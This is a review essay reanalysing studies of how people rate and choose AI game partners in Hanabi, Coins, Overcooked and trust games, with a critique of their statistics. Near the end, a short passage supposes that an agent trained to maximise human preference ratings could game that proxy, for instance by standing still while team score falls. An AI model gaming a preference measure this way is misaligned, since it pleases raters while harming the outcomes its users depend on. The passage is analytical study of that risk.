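Siu and colleagues classed participants as experts if they rated their own Hanabi experience at 6 or 7 out of 7, which gave 19 experts and ten novices. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort, and how well player and agent understood each other.

The reported differences are large, at more than one standard deviation on most of these items. But the tests comparing the two groups treated 87 ratings of Other-Play, three from each person, as if they came from 87 people. In the worst case, where each person gave the same rating all three times, the t-values would shrink by a factor of √3. The largest differences would still be significant, with p between about 0.002 and 0.007. The difference on "The team is playing well" would be borderline, with p about 0.05.

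Experienced players recognize familiar situations and respond to them almost automatically. Siu and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable partner makes this ability useless. A novice who knows no conventions has fewer expectations for the agent to violate. The explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of ratings.

The scores are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Experience correlated with score at 0.25 in games with SmartBot and 0.19 in games with Other-Play. Only the SmartBot correlation was significant, and the researchers took this as a sign that experience helped only with SmartBot. But with about 85 games each, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The published p-value of 0.0023 for SmartBot also looks like a misprint, since a correlation of 0.25 in that many games gives about 0.02.

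Ross Allen, one of the researchers, expected that players would trust the agent more if it could explain its moves after a game, even if it played exactly as before. If so, a developer could raise a partner's ratings without making it better at cooperating.

### Eight partners and 241 people

The 2021 study had only one learned agent, so it could not show whether people disliked learned partners in general or Other-Play in particular. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared eight agents. Besides SmartBot and Other-Play, they included HolmesBot, another rule-based agent, and Any-Play, a learned agent trained to cope with varied partners. Another, RandomBot, chose legal moves at random.

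The other three agents used off-belief learning, which starts without conventions and adds them back step by step. A level 1 agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random. When the partner says a card is green, the agent learns that the card is green and nothing more, because a random player would have been just as likely to give that hint whether or not the card was playable. But the agent also assumes that both players will play well from now on, so it still gives useful hints itself. It estimates the value of each move *a* as

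Q(a) = Σ P₀(s) × [points from a in s + expected later points in s]

The sum covers every situation *s* the agent might be in, and P₀(s) is the probability of that situation if all earlier moves had been random. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 player, who tends to share useful facts. Each higher level likewise interprets past moves as those of a player one level below. The 2025 study used levels 1, 2 and 4.

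Hu and colleagues had already tested these agents with a program that imitates human players. Other-Play averaged 8.6 points with this program, level 1 averaged 13.6 and level 4 averaged 16.8.

The 241 participants came from a university subject pool and mailing lists. After passing a test on the rules, each played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another. The first game with each agent was practice. Participants received $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, so they had a financial reason to value a partner that scored well.

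After each set of games, participants rated eight statements. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. The six statements were about teamwork, trust, predictability, how well each partner understood the other, and whether the team would do well in a future game. Because the last statement is about performance, the teamwork rating and the game score are not entirely separate.

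People rated RandomBot lowest and the off-belief agents among the highest. People can therefore like a learned partner, and the 2021 result applies to Other-Play rather than to learned agents in general. This is the study's firmest conclusion, because about 60 randomly assigned people rated each agent.

It is less clear whether the study reproduced the earlier preference for SmartBot. The main text describes the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable and says this agrees with the 2021 study, even though that study found a strong preference for SmartBot. But according to the appendix, Other-Play and Any-Play were rated markedly lower than the other agents. If the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play were close, the participants' experience might explain why. Most of the 2021 participants considered themselves experts, and the novices in that study rated the two agents about equally.

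### Measuring a partner without people

Human studies are slow, so Siu and colleagues wanted measures, calculated from games between programs, that would predict the teamwork rating. They had every pair of agents in a larger pool play 125 games in each seating order. The table gives averages for the eight agents that people also played with.

| Agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Variety of actions | Instantaneous coordination | Discards of cards known to be playable |
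|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.16 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.27 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.44 | 0.2% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 0.02 | 4.1% |

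The cross-play score is an agent's average with agents of other types. Variety of actions is the entropy of an agent's moves:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of turns on which the agent makes move *a*. There are 20 possible moves: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting at any of five colors or five numbers. An agent that always made the same move would have a variety of 0. One that used all 20 equally often would reach ln 20, or about 3.0.

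Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move tells an observer about the partner's next move. It is the mutual information

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where *a* is a player's move, *b* is the partner's next move and p(a, b) is how often they occur together. If the next move is unrelated to the one before, the result is zero. If a hint at a certain number nearly always leads the partner to play the same position in the hand, the result is high. The researchers expected people to like a moderate amount best. A partner that never responds to hints is useless, but one that reacts to every move at once may neglect plans that take several turns. They therefore fitted a curve with a peak in the middle instead of a straight line.

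The next table shows how each measure correlated with people's teamwork ratings.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with the participant | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curve) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
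| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |

Siu and colleagues conclude that several of these measures predict preference better than the score people earned with the agent. Without RandomBot, however, all the correlations are modest. Team score accounts for 4% of the variation in preference, variety for 9% and instantaneous coordination for 11%, calculated by squaring each correlation. None of the measures covers how warm a partner seems, which other researchers have tested as a predictor in the game Coins.

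### Moves that look like mistakes

The last two rows of the table are about dominated moves. A move is dominated if another available move is better whatever the partner does. Suppose the blue pile has reached 2, and the agent knows from hints that one of its cards is a blue 3. Playing the card earns a point. Discarding it gives up that point and leaves only one other blue 3 in the game. If the agent instead knows that the card is a blue 1, playing it would lose the team a life and gain nothing.

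Such moves are especially irritating in Hanabi because the human can see the agent's cards and remembers the hints, and so knows the agent had the information it needed.

To see which moves annoyed people, the researchers added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". They left "questionable" undefined to avoid influencing the answers. Of the clicks after an agent played a card, 43% were for cards that the agent's information showed to be unplayable. Of the clicks after a discard, 13% were for cards that its information showed to be playable. In games between programs, nearly every agent made each of these mistakes on about 1% of turns or fewer, so people apparently singled these mistakes out.

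The share of clicks doesn't show how often people objected to dominated moves, because it leaves out the dominated moves that drew no click. Many of the clicks may also have been about RandomBot's moves, since about a quarter of the participants would have played with it.

Across agents, however, playing cards known to be unplayable had no significant correlation with the ratings once RandomBot was excluded. With RandomBot included, the correlation was positive, which would suggest that people liked partners that wasted lives. Siu and colleagues explain that RandomBot and HolmesBot lose so early that they rarely get the chance to make this mistake. Where the button and the correlation differ, the button is more convincing because it records a reaction to a particular move, while the correlation depends on everything else that differs between the agents.

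The paper also estimates that raising the share of discarded playable cards by one percentage point lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. But this estimate excludes RandomBot, and the other agents' shares ranged only from 0.0% to 0.5%, so one percentage point is twice the range in the data. With RandomBot included, the estimated drop is 2.5 points.

### Eight agents or 480 ratings?

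The p-values in the 2025 study depend on how many independent observations it has. For a correlation r among n observations, the test uses

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Context independence, one of the measures, is how consistently a move keeps the same meaning across situations. Its correlation with the ratings was −0.028 (p = 0.542). These values imply a t-statistic of about 0.61 in absolute value and a sample size of roughly 480, almost exactly two ratings from each of 241 people.

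That number is reasonable for comparing the ratings of particular agents. To learn whether people like agents that vary their moves, researchers need many agents with different amounts of variety, and this study had only eight. Everyone who rated SmartBot rated an agent with a variety of 2.73, so another thousand people would make its average rating more precise without showing how people rate agents with more or less variety.

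A measure that is the same for everyone who plays with an agent can only explain differences between the agents' average ratings. This gives a simple relation:

r = r_agents × η

Here r is the correlation across all the ratings, r_agents is the correlation across the agents' averages, and η² is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between agents. The paper's main results do not include η, but with RandomBot excluded, η must be at least 0.332, because the curve for instantaneous coordination reaches that figure. For variety, r is 0.301, so r_agents can be at most 0.301 / 0.332, or about 0.91.

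With seven agents, a correlation of 0.91 has a p-value of about 0.005. The researchers had set their threshold at 0.0028 because they were running 18 tests, so even in this most favorable case, the result for variety would not be significant if agents were the unit of analysis. If η were 0.40 instead, r_agents would be 0.75, which would barely miss even the ordinary 5% threshold.

Including a single agent, RandomBot, changes the correlation for variety from 0.30 to −0.09. It is reasonable to leave RandomBot out, since nobody wants a partner that plays at random, but one unusual case would not change the sign of a result based on hundreds of independent cases.

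The agents also differ in many ways at once. The study had four such statistical measures: variety, instantaneous coordination, context independence and the variety of partners' responses. On all four, the three off-belief agents are at one end, followed in order by Other-Play, SmartBot, Any-Play and HolmesBot, with one near-tie. The four measures are therefore almost interchangeable in this sample. People may have liked the off-belief agents for their varied moves, but it may equally have been because these agents interpreted hints literally or rarely threw away good cards.

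If a measure ranked the seven agents at random, three particular agents would take either the top three or the bottom three places about 6% of the time (2 in 35). The researchers tested about ten measures, so it would not be very surprising if one separated the well-liked off-belief agents from the rest by chance.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They chose existing agents instead of designing them for the experiment, and the measures were too closely related to analyze together. They also note that a different pool of agents could change the cross-play result. It could also change the results for every other measure in the table.

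### Did these measures beat the score?

The comparison with team score has further problems. Each agent's variety is an average over a large number of games between programs, so it contains almost no random error. The team score is one participant's average over three games, which depends heavily on the cards. Random error in a predictor lowers its correlation:

observed r = true r × √reliability

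Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences rather than luck. If a three-game average had a reliability of about 0.45, the observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.30, the same as for variety. This correction assumes that participants judged the partnership's underlying quality. If a lucky deck also made them like the partner more, the correction should be smaller. A fairer comparison would use each agent's average score with all its human partners, which would also take only eight values.

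The gap between 0.30 and 0.20 is small. If variety and team score had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten with about 420 ratings, even if all the ratings were independent. Instantaneous coordination also has an advantage because it was fitted with a curve, which has one more adjustable number than a straight line and can never fit the same data worse.

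The study therefore doesn't establish that these measures predict preference better than the score does, but it shows that people's own scores explain only a small part of their ratings. This is consistent with the 2021 results for the four high-scoring players.

The cross-play result is as uncertain as the 2021 result for scores. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest cross-play scores but relatively low ratings, so an agent that plays well with unfamiliar programs does not always please people, although many developers assume it will. Still, a correlation near zero across seven agents has a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence of no effect.

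Programs that imitate people may be better test partners. The off-belief agents ranked ahead of Other-Play when tested with Hu and colleagues' imitation program, which agrees with the later human ratings, although this is only one comparison. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides programs of this kind as standard test partners and includes off-belief learning among its baselines. These programs make scores easier to estimate, but the scores don't measure people's opinions of the agents.

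A study of what people like would need dozens of agents, or several versions of one agent that differ in a single respect, rather than more ratings of the same few agents. The Hanabi sample in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* has 94 people but only two artificial agents, which was enough for its aim of validating a questionnaire. The 2021 paper suggests a suitable change for comparing versions of one agent, a filter that stops a learned agent from making obvious mistakes. If people rated Other-Play higher with the filter than without it, those mistakes would probably be the reason, because the rest of the agent would be the same.

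## Saying which partner you like and choosing it: the Coins experiments

The Hanabi players' stated preferences had no consequences. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three studies in which 501 people played a simple game called Coins. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 stated which of two partners they preferred, while those in Study 3 made a real choice between playing another round with their partner and playing it alone. In all three studies, people's impressions of a partner predicted their preferences better than the points they had earned with it did.

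### A game about taking coins

Two players of different colors, say red and blue, move around a small room where red and blue coins appear at random. A player collects a coin by stepping on it. In Study 1, a player earned 1 point for each coin they collected, but if the coin was the other player's color, the other player lost 2 points. For Studies 2 and 3, the researchers added 2 to every payoff so that nobody could lose points, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

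| Coin taken | Study 1: taker | Study 1: other player | Studies 2 and 3: taker | Studies 2 and 3: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker's own color | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's color | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

With the published settings, about 18 coins appear in a one-minute round, nine of each color. Under Study 1's rules, two equally quick players who take only their own color earn 9 points each. If both take whatever they can reach, each collects nine coins, half of them the other player's color, and scores 9 − (2 × 4.5) = 0. But if one player takes everything they can reach while the other takes only their own color, the first earns 13.5 points and the other scores −4.5.

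Each player therefore does better by taking every coin, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This makes Coins a social dilemma. Each player has a separate score, unlike in Hanabi, and "score" in McKee and colleagues' analysis means the participant's own.

### Four partners

The researchers trained agents by self-play and varied how much weight each one gave to the other player's points. An agent tried to maximize

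U = r_self × cos θ + r_other × sin θ

where r_self is its own reward and r_other is the other player's. With θ at 0°, the agent is selfish, because cos 0° is 1 and sin 0° is 0. With θ at 45°, it is prosocial and gives both players' points the same weight, about 0.71. Taking the other player's coin is then worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71, so the agent learns to leave it alone. The selfish agents never learned to do this.

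The researchers also made one selfish and one prosocial agent clumsy by replacing half of their moves with random ones. This gave four partners: steady selfish, clumsy selfish, steady prosocial and clumsy prosocial.

McKee and colleagues chose these two changes to match two judgments that, according to social psychologists, people make quickly about any stranger. Warmth is how closely the stranger's goals seem to align with one's own. Competence is how capable the stranger seems of achieving those goals. They expected prosocial agents to seem warmer and steady agents to seem more competent.

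Participants rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" a partner was on five-point scales from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. The published averages go as low as 0.75, so the researchers evidently counted "not at all" as 0.

Both predictions held. In Study 1, prosocial agents averaged 2.52 for warmth and selfish ones 0.75. Steady agents averaged 2.53 for competence and clumsy ones 2.00. But judgments of warmth and competence were not fully separate. Participants rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones (2.42 and 2.10), and clumsy agents as slightly warmer than steady ones (1.73 and 1.55).

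### Two ways of measuring preference

Study 1 had 101 participants and Study 2 had 99. Each person played 12 rounds, three with each of four partners, and rated the partner after every round. After every second round, they compared the last two partners on a five-point scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", so each person compared all six possible pairs.

In Study 3, each of 301 participants played one round with one randomly chosen partner and rated it. They learned only afterwards that there would be another round, and were asked whether they wanted to play it alone or with the same partner. They then played the round they had chosen, earning 2 cents a point. McKee and colleagues gave each person a single partner because earlier partners might have influenced the choice, and because tired participants might have chosen carelessly.

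### What predicted people's preferences

McKee and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds ratio for warmth in Study 3 was 2.10. If competence stays the same, one extra point of warmth multiplies the odds of choosing to play again with the partner rather than alone by 2.10, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. For a participant who starts with a 50% chance of choosing the partner, the odds rise from 1 to 2.10 and the probability rises to 2.10 / 3.10, or 68%. For one who starts at 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.525 and the probability rises to 34%.

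In Studies 1 and 2, the odds ratio applies to the strength of a stated preference, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is "no preference" and 0.75 is "prefer". An odds ratio of 2.23 raises the expected answer from 0.5 to 0.69, most of the way to "prefer". An odds ratio below 1 lowers it.

The table also compares models that predict preferences from the participant's score, from which agents they had played with, or from their ratings of warmth and competence. R² measures how much of the variation in preferences a model accounts for. AIC measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and lower is better.

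| Result | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | no detectable effect |
| AIC: score | 1697.2 | 2049.4 | 390.5 |
| AIC: which agents | 1661.9 | 1608.7 | 372.5 |
| AIC: warmth and competence | 1611.2 | 1510.4 | 356.2 |
| R²: score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
| R²: which agents | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
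| R²: warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |

An AIC difference of more than about 10 usually counts as strong evidence, and in every study the AIC was at least 34 lower for the ratings than for the score. The score still mattered when the researchers put all three factors into one model. With each factor measured in standard deviations, the odds ratios in the three studies were 3.02, 5.56 and 2.27 for warmth, and 2.13, 1.50 and 1.47 for score.

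The comparison somewhat favors the ratings over the score, because participants never saw their total. The screen showed only the three most recent coins that either player had taken, so participants had to guess how well they were doing. They also gave their ratings shortly before stating a preference or making a choice, so a passing mood could have affected both. The studies show that impressions contain information about preferences that scores don't. They are weaker evidence that people would care more about warmth than about points if they could see their total.

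### Why people liked competent partners less

In every study, participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one. The researchers did not expect competence to count against a partner, because people often want partners who are both warm and competent. The payoffs may explain this preference. A skilled selfish agent reaches more of the participant's coins, and for each one it collects in Study 1, the participant loses 2 points and the chance to earn 1.

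Nothing a partner did in Study 1 could raise the participant's score. When a partner took its own coins, the participant got nothing, and when it took the participant's coins, the participant lost points, so participants would have scored highest with a partner that never moved.

In Study 2, by contrast, a partner that collects its own coins earns the participant 2 points each time, so skill in a prosocial partner can be useful. Yet the odds ratio for competence barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.81, and competence still counted against a partner after the researchers adjusted for the score. Lost points are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

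The longer journal version, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2024), suggests that the instructions may have made the game seem competitive, so participants might have understood "competent" as "good at beating me". The higher competence ratings for selfish agents fit this suggestion. So do the descriptions participants wrote at the end. In Study 2, people used slightly more positive language for partners they had rated as more competent, even though they preferred those partners less.

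The analysis also assumes that competence has the same effect in every partner. People probably like skill in a prosocial partner and dislike it in a selfish one, and a single odds ratio averages the two effects. Separate estimates for the selfish and prosocial agents would show whether people disliked competence itself or only competence in selfish agents.

### Cooperative, or easy to rob?

A prosocial agent leaves the participant's coins alone and has no reason to retaliate if the participant takes the agent's coins. People could therefore like it because it cooperates or because they can safely exploit it. Participants' remarks support both explanations. One wrote that a prosocial partner was "almost too cautious in going after coins which worked for me". Another admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and felt bad about it. A third said of a partner that was too nice,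 "I tried not to take many points from them".

The angriest remark came from a participant who had played with a selfish agent and complained that "we both could have benefited by collecting our own colors". This participant, at least, wanted a partner that would cooperate, not just one that was easy to exploit.

Warmth ratings still predicted preference among people with the same score, so the extra points from exploiting a partner can't fully explain why people liked the prosocial agents. The most direct test would be whether people who took few of their partner's coins liked the prosocial agents as much as people who took many. The game recorded every coin, so the researchers could have made this comparison, but they do not report it.

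Other studies disagree about how readily people exploit an AI. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, summarize earlier studies as showing that people exploit AI agents more readily than they exploit humans. Two newer experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects and faces the same temptation as in Coins. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), nearly half of the participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, while about a quarter expected defection and defected. Fewer expected cooperation but defected, whether the partner was labeled "AI" or "human".

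In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played the game repeatedly and chatted with their partner before each round. The most common strategy with the AI was to always cooperate, used by 40% of people, compared with 15% of those who had a human partner. But when cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had almost always defected first. Most people apparently don't take advantage of a cooperative AI, but enough do to affect an average preference rating.

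### Did people choose what they said they liked?

McKee and colleagues report a "close correspondence" between stated and revealed preferences. The best evidence is that the agents ranked in the same order on both measures. People favored the prosocial agents over the selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent over the steady selfish one. Warmth also had a similar effect on stated preferences and choices.

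However, the people who stated preferences (Studies 1 and 2) were not the people who chose a partner (Study 3). The results show that the two groups tended to favor the same kinds of agent, but not that a person's stated preference predicts their own choice. The averages might look much the same even if a third of participants chose against their stated preference. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people state a preference and choose a partner, with some choosing first so that the question does not influence their choice.

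The two measures also involve different alternatives. Participants compared two partners in Studies 1 and 2, while in Study 3 they chose between playing with a partner and playing alone. Someone can prefer one of two partners and still choose to play alone, so a pairwise comparison doesn't show whether they would want to play with either one.

But playing alone could also earn a participant more. If coins appear at the same rate in a solo round, one player could collect all 18 and earn 54 points, while each player in a perfectly cooperative pair earns (9 × 3) + (9 × 2) = 45. A new coin appears about every 17 steps, and two random squares in the room are about seven steps apart, so a quick player could reach most of the coins. A participant might like a partner and still play alone for the money. Those who chose the partner may have given up a few cents for company, or they may not have realized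 that they could earn more alone, since they had played alone only in the practice round.

The two measures differ most clearly on competence, which lowered stated preference but had no detectable effect on choice. The 2022 paper's main text reports that competence still predicted choices in Study 3 after adjusting for score, but its appendix gives p = 0.44, and the 2024 version corrects the text. The lack of a detectable effect is also hard to interpret because each person made only one choice. If the estimate for competence was about as precise as the one for warmth, its 95% interval ran from roughly 0.8 to 1.25. An effect as large as the one in Study 2 would be near the edge of that range, so the studies may not disagree.

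In their moon-landing study, Simmons and colleagues ask participants about this choice instead of offering it. After playing both alone and with an agent, participants report on a questionnaire which they preferred. They can answer from experience, but nothing depends on their answer. Asking this question and then letting participants choose how to play one more round would measure both stated preference and choice in the same people.

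### Later experiments with a choice of partner

In Coins, people knew who had taken their coins. When people can't tell partners apart so easily, the more generous one isn't always chosen. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of choice with a trust game. A human selector started with 10 points and asked two candidates a question. After reading their answers, the selector could keep the points or give them to one candidate, who received triple the amount and returned some of the 30 points. Some candidates were people and others were bots running on the language model GPT-4o.

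In the first experiment, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points and the people they competed with returned 11.4. Yet selectors who did not know which candidates were bots chose a human 53% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. They expected humans and bots to return about the same amount. By the last round, they expected humans to return 13.7 points, but the true average was 9.7. They had apparently attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans.

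In the second experiment, some selectors saw labels identifying which candidates were bots. These selectors chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% of the time in the last five. Both figures differ only modestly from 50% (p = 0.038 for each, with 15 groups of players). *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), the group's extended version with 975 participants, reports the same change. People came to prefer the more generous partners, as in Coins, but only once they could recognize them. The selectors may have chosen the candidate that paid best without liking it more.

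A label can influence choices even when it gives no information about behavior. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three. Any two players could agree on how to split 12 points and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them "AI". When players labelled "Human" faced one opponent with each label and made a two-player deal, they made it with the other "Human" 62.9% of the time. In mixed groups, "AI" players earned about 18% less per round.

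This disadvantage showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds, while the bots in the trust game overcame theirs. One likely reason is that the bots were more generous, and selectors who tried them learned this. The players labelled "AI" were ordinary people, so selectors had no extra generosity to discover. Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether people kept more points for themselves in deals with "AI" partners. They kept 5.37 points on average, compared with 5.26 with "Human" partners, which is not clear evidence of exploitation.

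None of these experiments shows that warmth itself causes people to choose a partner, because the researchers did not vary warmth separately from behavior. Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026) come closer in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. They varied how warm and how competent partners appeared in a trust game with 400 people. Participants trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partners appeared cold. This suggests that warmth affects decisions with consequences, but participants were deciding how far to trust a partner, not whether to keep it.

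### Training agents to be preferred

If people's preferences contain information that scores miss, developers could train agents to be preferred, as McKee and colleagues suggest. In the 2024 version, they compare this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models to produce answers people are likely to prefer. They also warn about Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

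Training an agent to maximize its preference rating could go wrong in Coins. In Study 1, people preferred partners that seemed warm and not very competent. Suppose an agent trained this way learned to stand still. A participant who took every coin would earn 18 points, twice as many as in a cooperative pair, but the agent would lose 18, so the team score would fall from 18 to 0. Nobody has tested whether people would prefer such an agent, and some would probably feel guilty. But a developer who looked only at preference ratings would miss the drop in team score.

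Jiang and colleagues suggest that the bots' generosity may come from training on human ratings, because raters tend to favor generous answers. If so, training the bots to please people had the side effect of leading selectors to trust other humans too much, which no rating of the bots would have captured.

Preferences and results can also diverge when the AI advises a player or acts for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three and gave them a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An Advisor suggested offers, a Coach commented on the player's own offers, and a Delegate traded on the player's behalf. All three used the same language model. More participants preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. The AI's offers were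 better for the group than the players' own in all three games, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored them.

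## Preference as a test of new training methods: silent partners in Overcooked

In Coins, people's impressions of a partner predicted their preferences better than the points they earned did. Papers that propose a new way to train an Overcooked partner usually report that people both scored higher with the new partner and preferred it. It is less clear what the preference adds when the score already favors the same partner, or how much the result depends on which comparison partners, kitchens and questions the researchers chose.

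### Fictitious co-play

The agents that did best with people in Carroll and colleagues' study had trained with a model of human play, which required recordings of human games. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained a better partner without recordings. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. They first train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents settle on different conventions. They save three versions of each agent: the untrained one, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished one. This produces 96 partners, from beginners to experts. In the second stage, a new agent trains with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

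The researchers tested four agents as partners for 114 people from Prolific: a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained with each other, an agent trained with a model of human play, and a fictitious co-play agent that trained only with finished partners. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five standard kitchens, and earned 10 cents for every dish. After every second game, participants rated on a five-point scale which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

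People scored highest with the fictitious co-play agent and preferred it to every rival, but the preference was weaker than the advantage in score. The published t-values are hard to compare directly because t grows with the number of observations, and there were about 456 games with each type of partner but only about 114 direct comparisons between any two types. Dividing each t by the square root of its number of observations gives a rough effect size in standard deviations.

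| Rival | t for score | t for preference | Effect on score | Effect on preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Population of 32 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Trained with a human model | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Finished partners only | 14.4 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The new agent outscored the version trained only with finished partners by the widest margin, but people preferred it most strongly over the self-play agent. Their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model barely passed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.047), so the paper's description of a "strong subjective preference" over all the rivals overstates the result.

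A comparison between two of the rivals is more informative, because people earned about the same with both but significantly preferred the agent trained on a human model to the population agent (p = 0.003). Some participants complained of partners that "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way", which can be irritating even when it doesn't lower the score.

### A partner that is often out of sight

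Cooperation is harder when the cooks can't always see each other. Yang, Jeong and colleagues studied this in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026), using a game much like Overcooked in which two cooks grill meat or mushrooms, boil rice and serve burritos. Each cook sees only the area around them.

Their agent, PIP, learns with artificial partners produced by a generative model that imitates many styles of play. A model given only one cook's view tends to confuse these styles, so the researchers first train a teacher model on what both cooks can see, then use it to train a second model that is given only one cook's view. A separate network in PIP estimates where the hidden partner is and what they will probably do next.

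Sixty-six people played one two-minute game with each of three partners, in random order and without knowing which was which. The rival methods, GAMMA and GOAT, also train with partners from a generative model, and GOAT's training searches for partners that it cooperates with badly. The current score stayed on the screen during play. After each game, participants answered questions on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers into six categories. At the end, participants ranked the three partners.

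| Result or rating | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
| Ranked first | 10 (15.2%) | 8 (12.1%) | 48 (72.7%) |
| Coordination | 3.68 | 3.26 | 5.01 |
| Predictability | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Adaptability | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Complementary roles | 3.09 | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Subjective experience | 3.33 | 3.13 | 5.02 |
| Overall | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

PIP's average score was 34% above GAMMA's and 29% above GOAT's. Its lead over each was significant for the score, the ranking and all six ratings after correction for multiple tests. Forty-eight participants ranked PIP first, far more than the 22 or so expected if they had ranked the partners at random.

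### Six partners, one short game each

In a November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to play in unfamiliar kitchens as well as with unfamiliar people. Their method, CECP, uses the two stages of fictitious co-play but has every agent practice in many computer-generated kitchens. The final agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's next move.

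The 73 participants played one game of 200 time steps with each of six partners, including one trained by fictitious co-play. After each game, they rated whether the agent adapted to them, was consistent, acted like a human, got in their way or was frustrating, and whether they enjoyed playing with it. The seventh item was the unfinished sentence "Overall, I felt that the agent's ability to coordinate with me was...", which doesn't fit the published scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

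Participants scored significantly higher with CECP than with any other partner. They also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the ratings for human-likeness, enjoyment, consistency and coordination in the text, and they did not ask participants which partner they would choose. Comparing CECP with five other partners on seven items allows 35 comparisons, so one or two would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if all six partners were equally good.

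The adaptability rating has some independent support. CECP has a memory, unlike the agent that Sarkar and colleagues' participants praised for adapting, and it changed its play to suit its partner's skill in games with other programs. When two pots were partly full, for example, CECP put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner was skilled, even though that pot would still need another onion, but with an unskilled partner it more often used the pot that needed only one, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Nobody has shown that CECP did this with the people who rated it.

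### Partners that people can control

Method comparisons give participants different programs, so it is hard to tell which difference they are responding to. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, avoided this by changing how much control people had over a single program. Their agent trains with a set of adjustable rewards:

total reward = team reward + ω₁ × (dishes it delivers) + ω₂ × (onions it puts in a pot) + ω₃ × (soups it plates)

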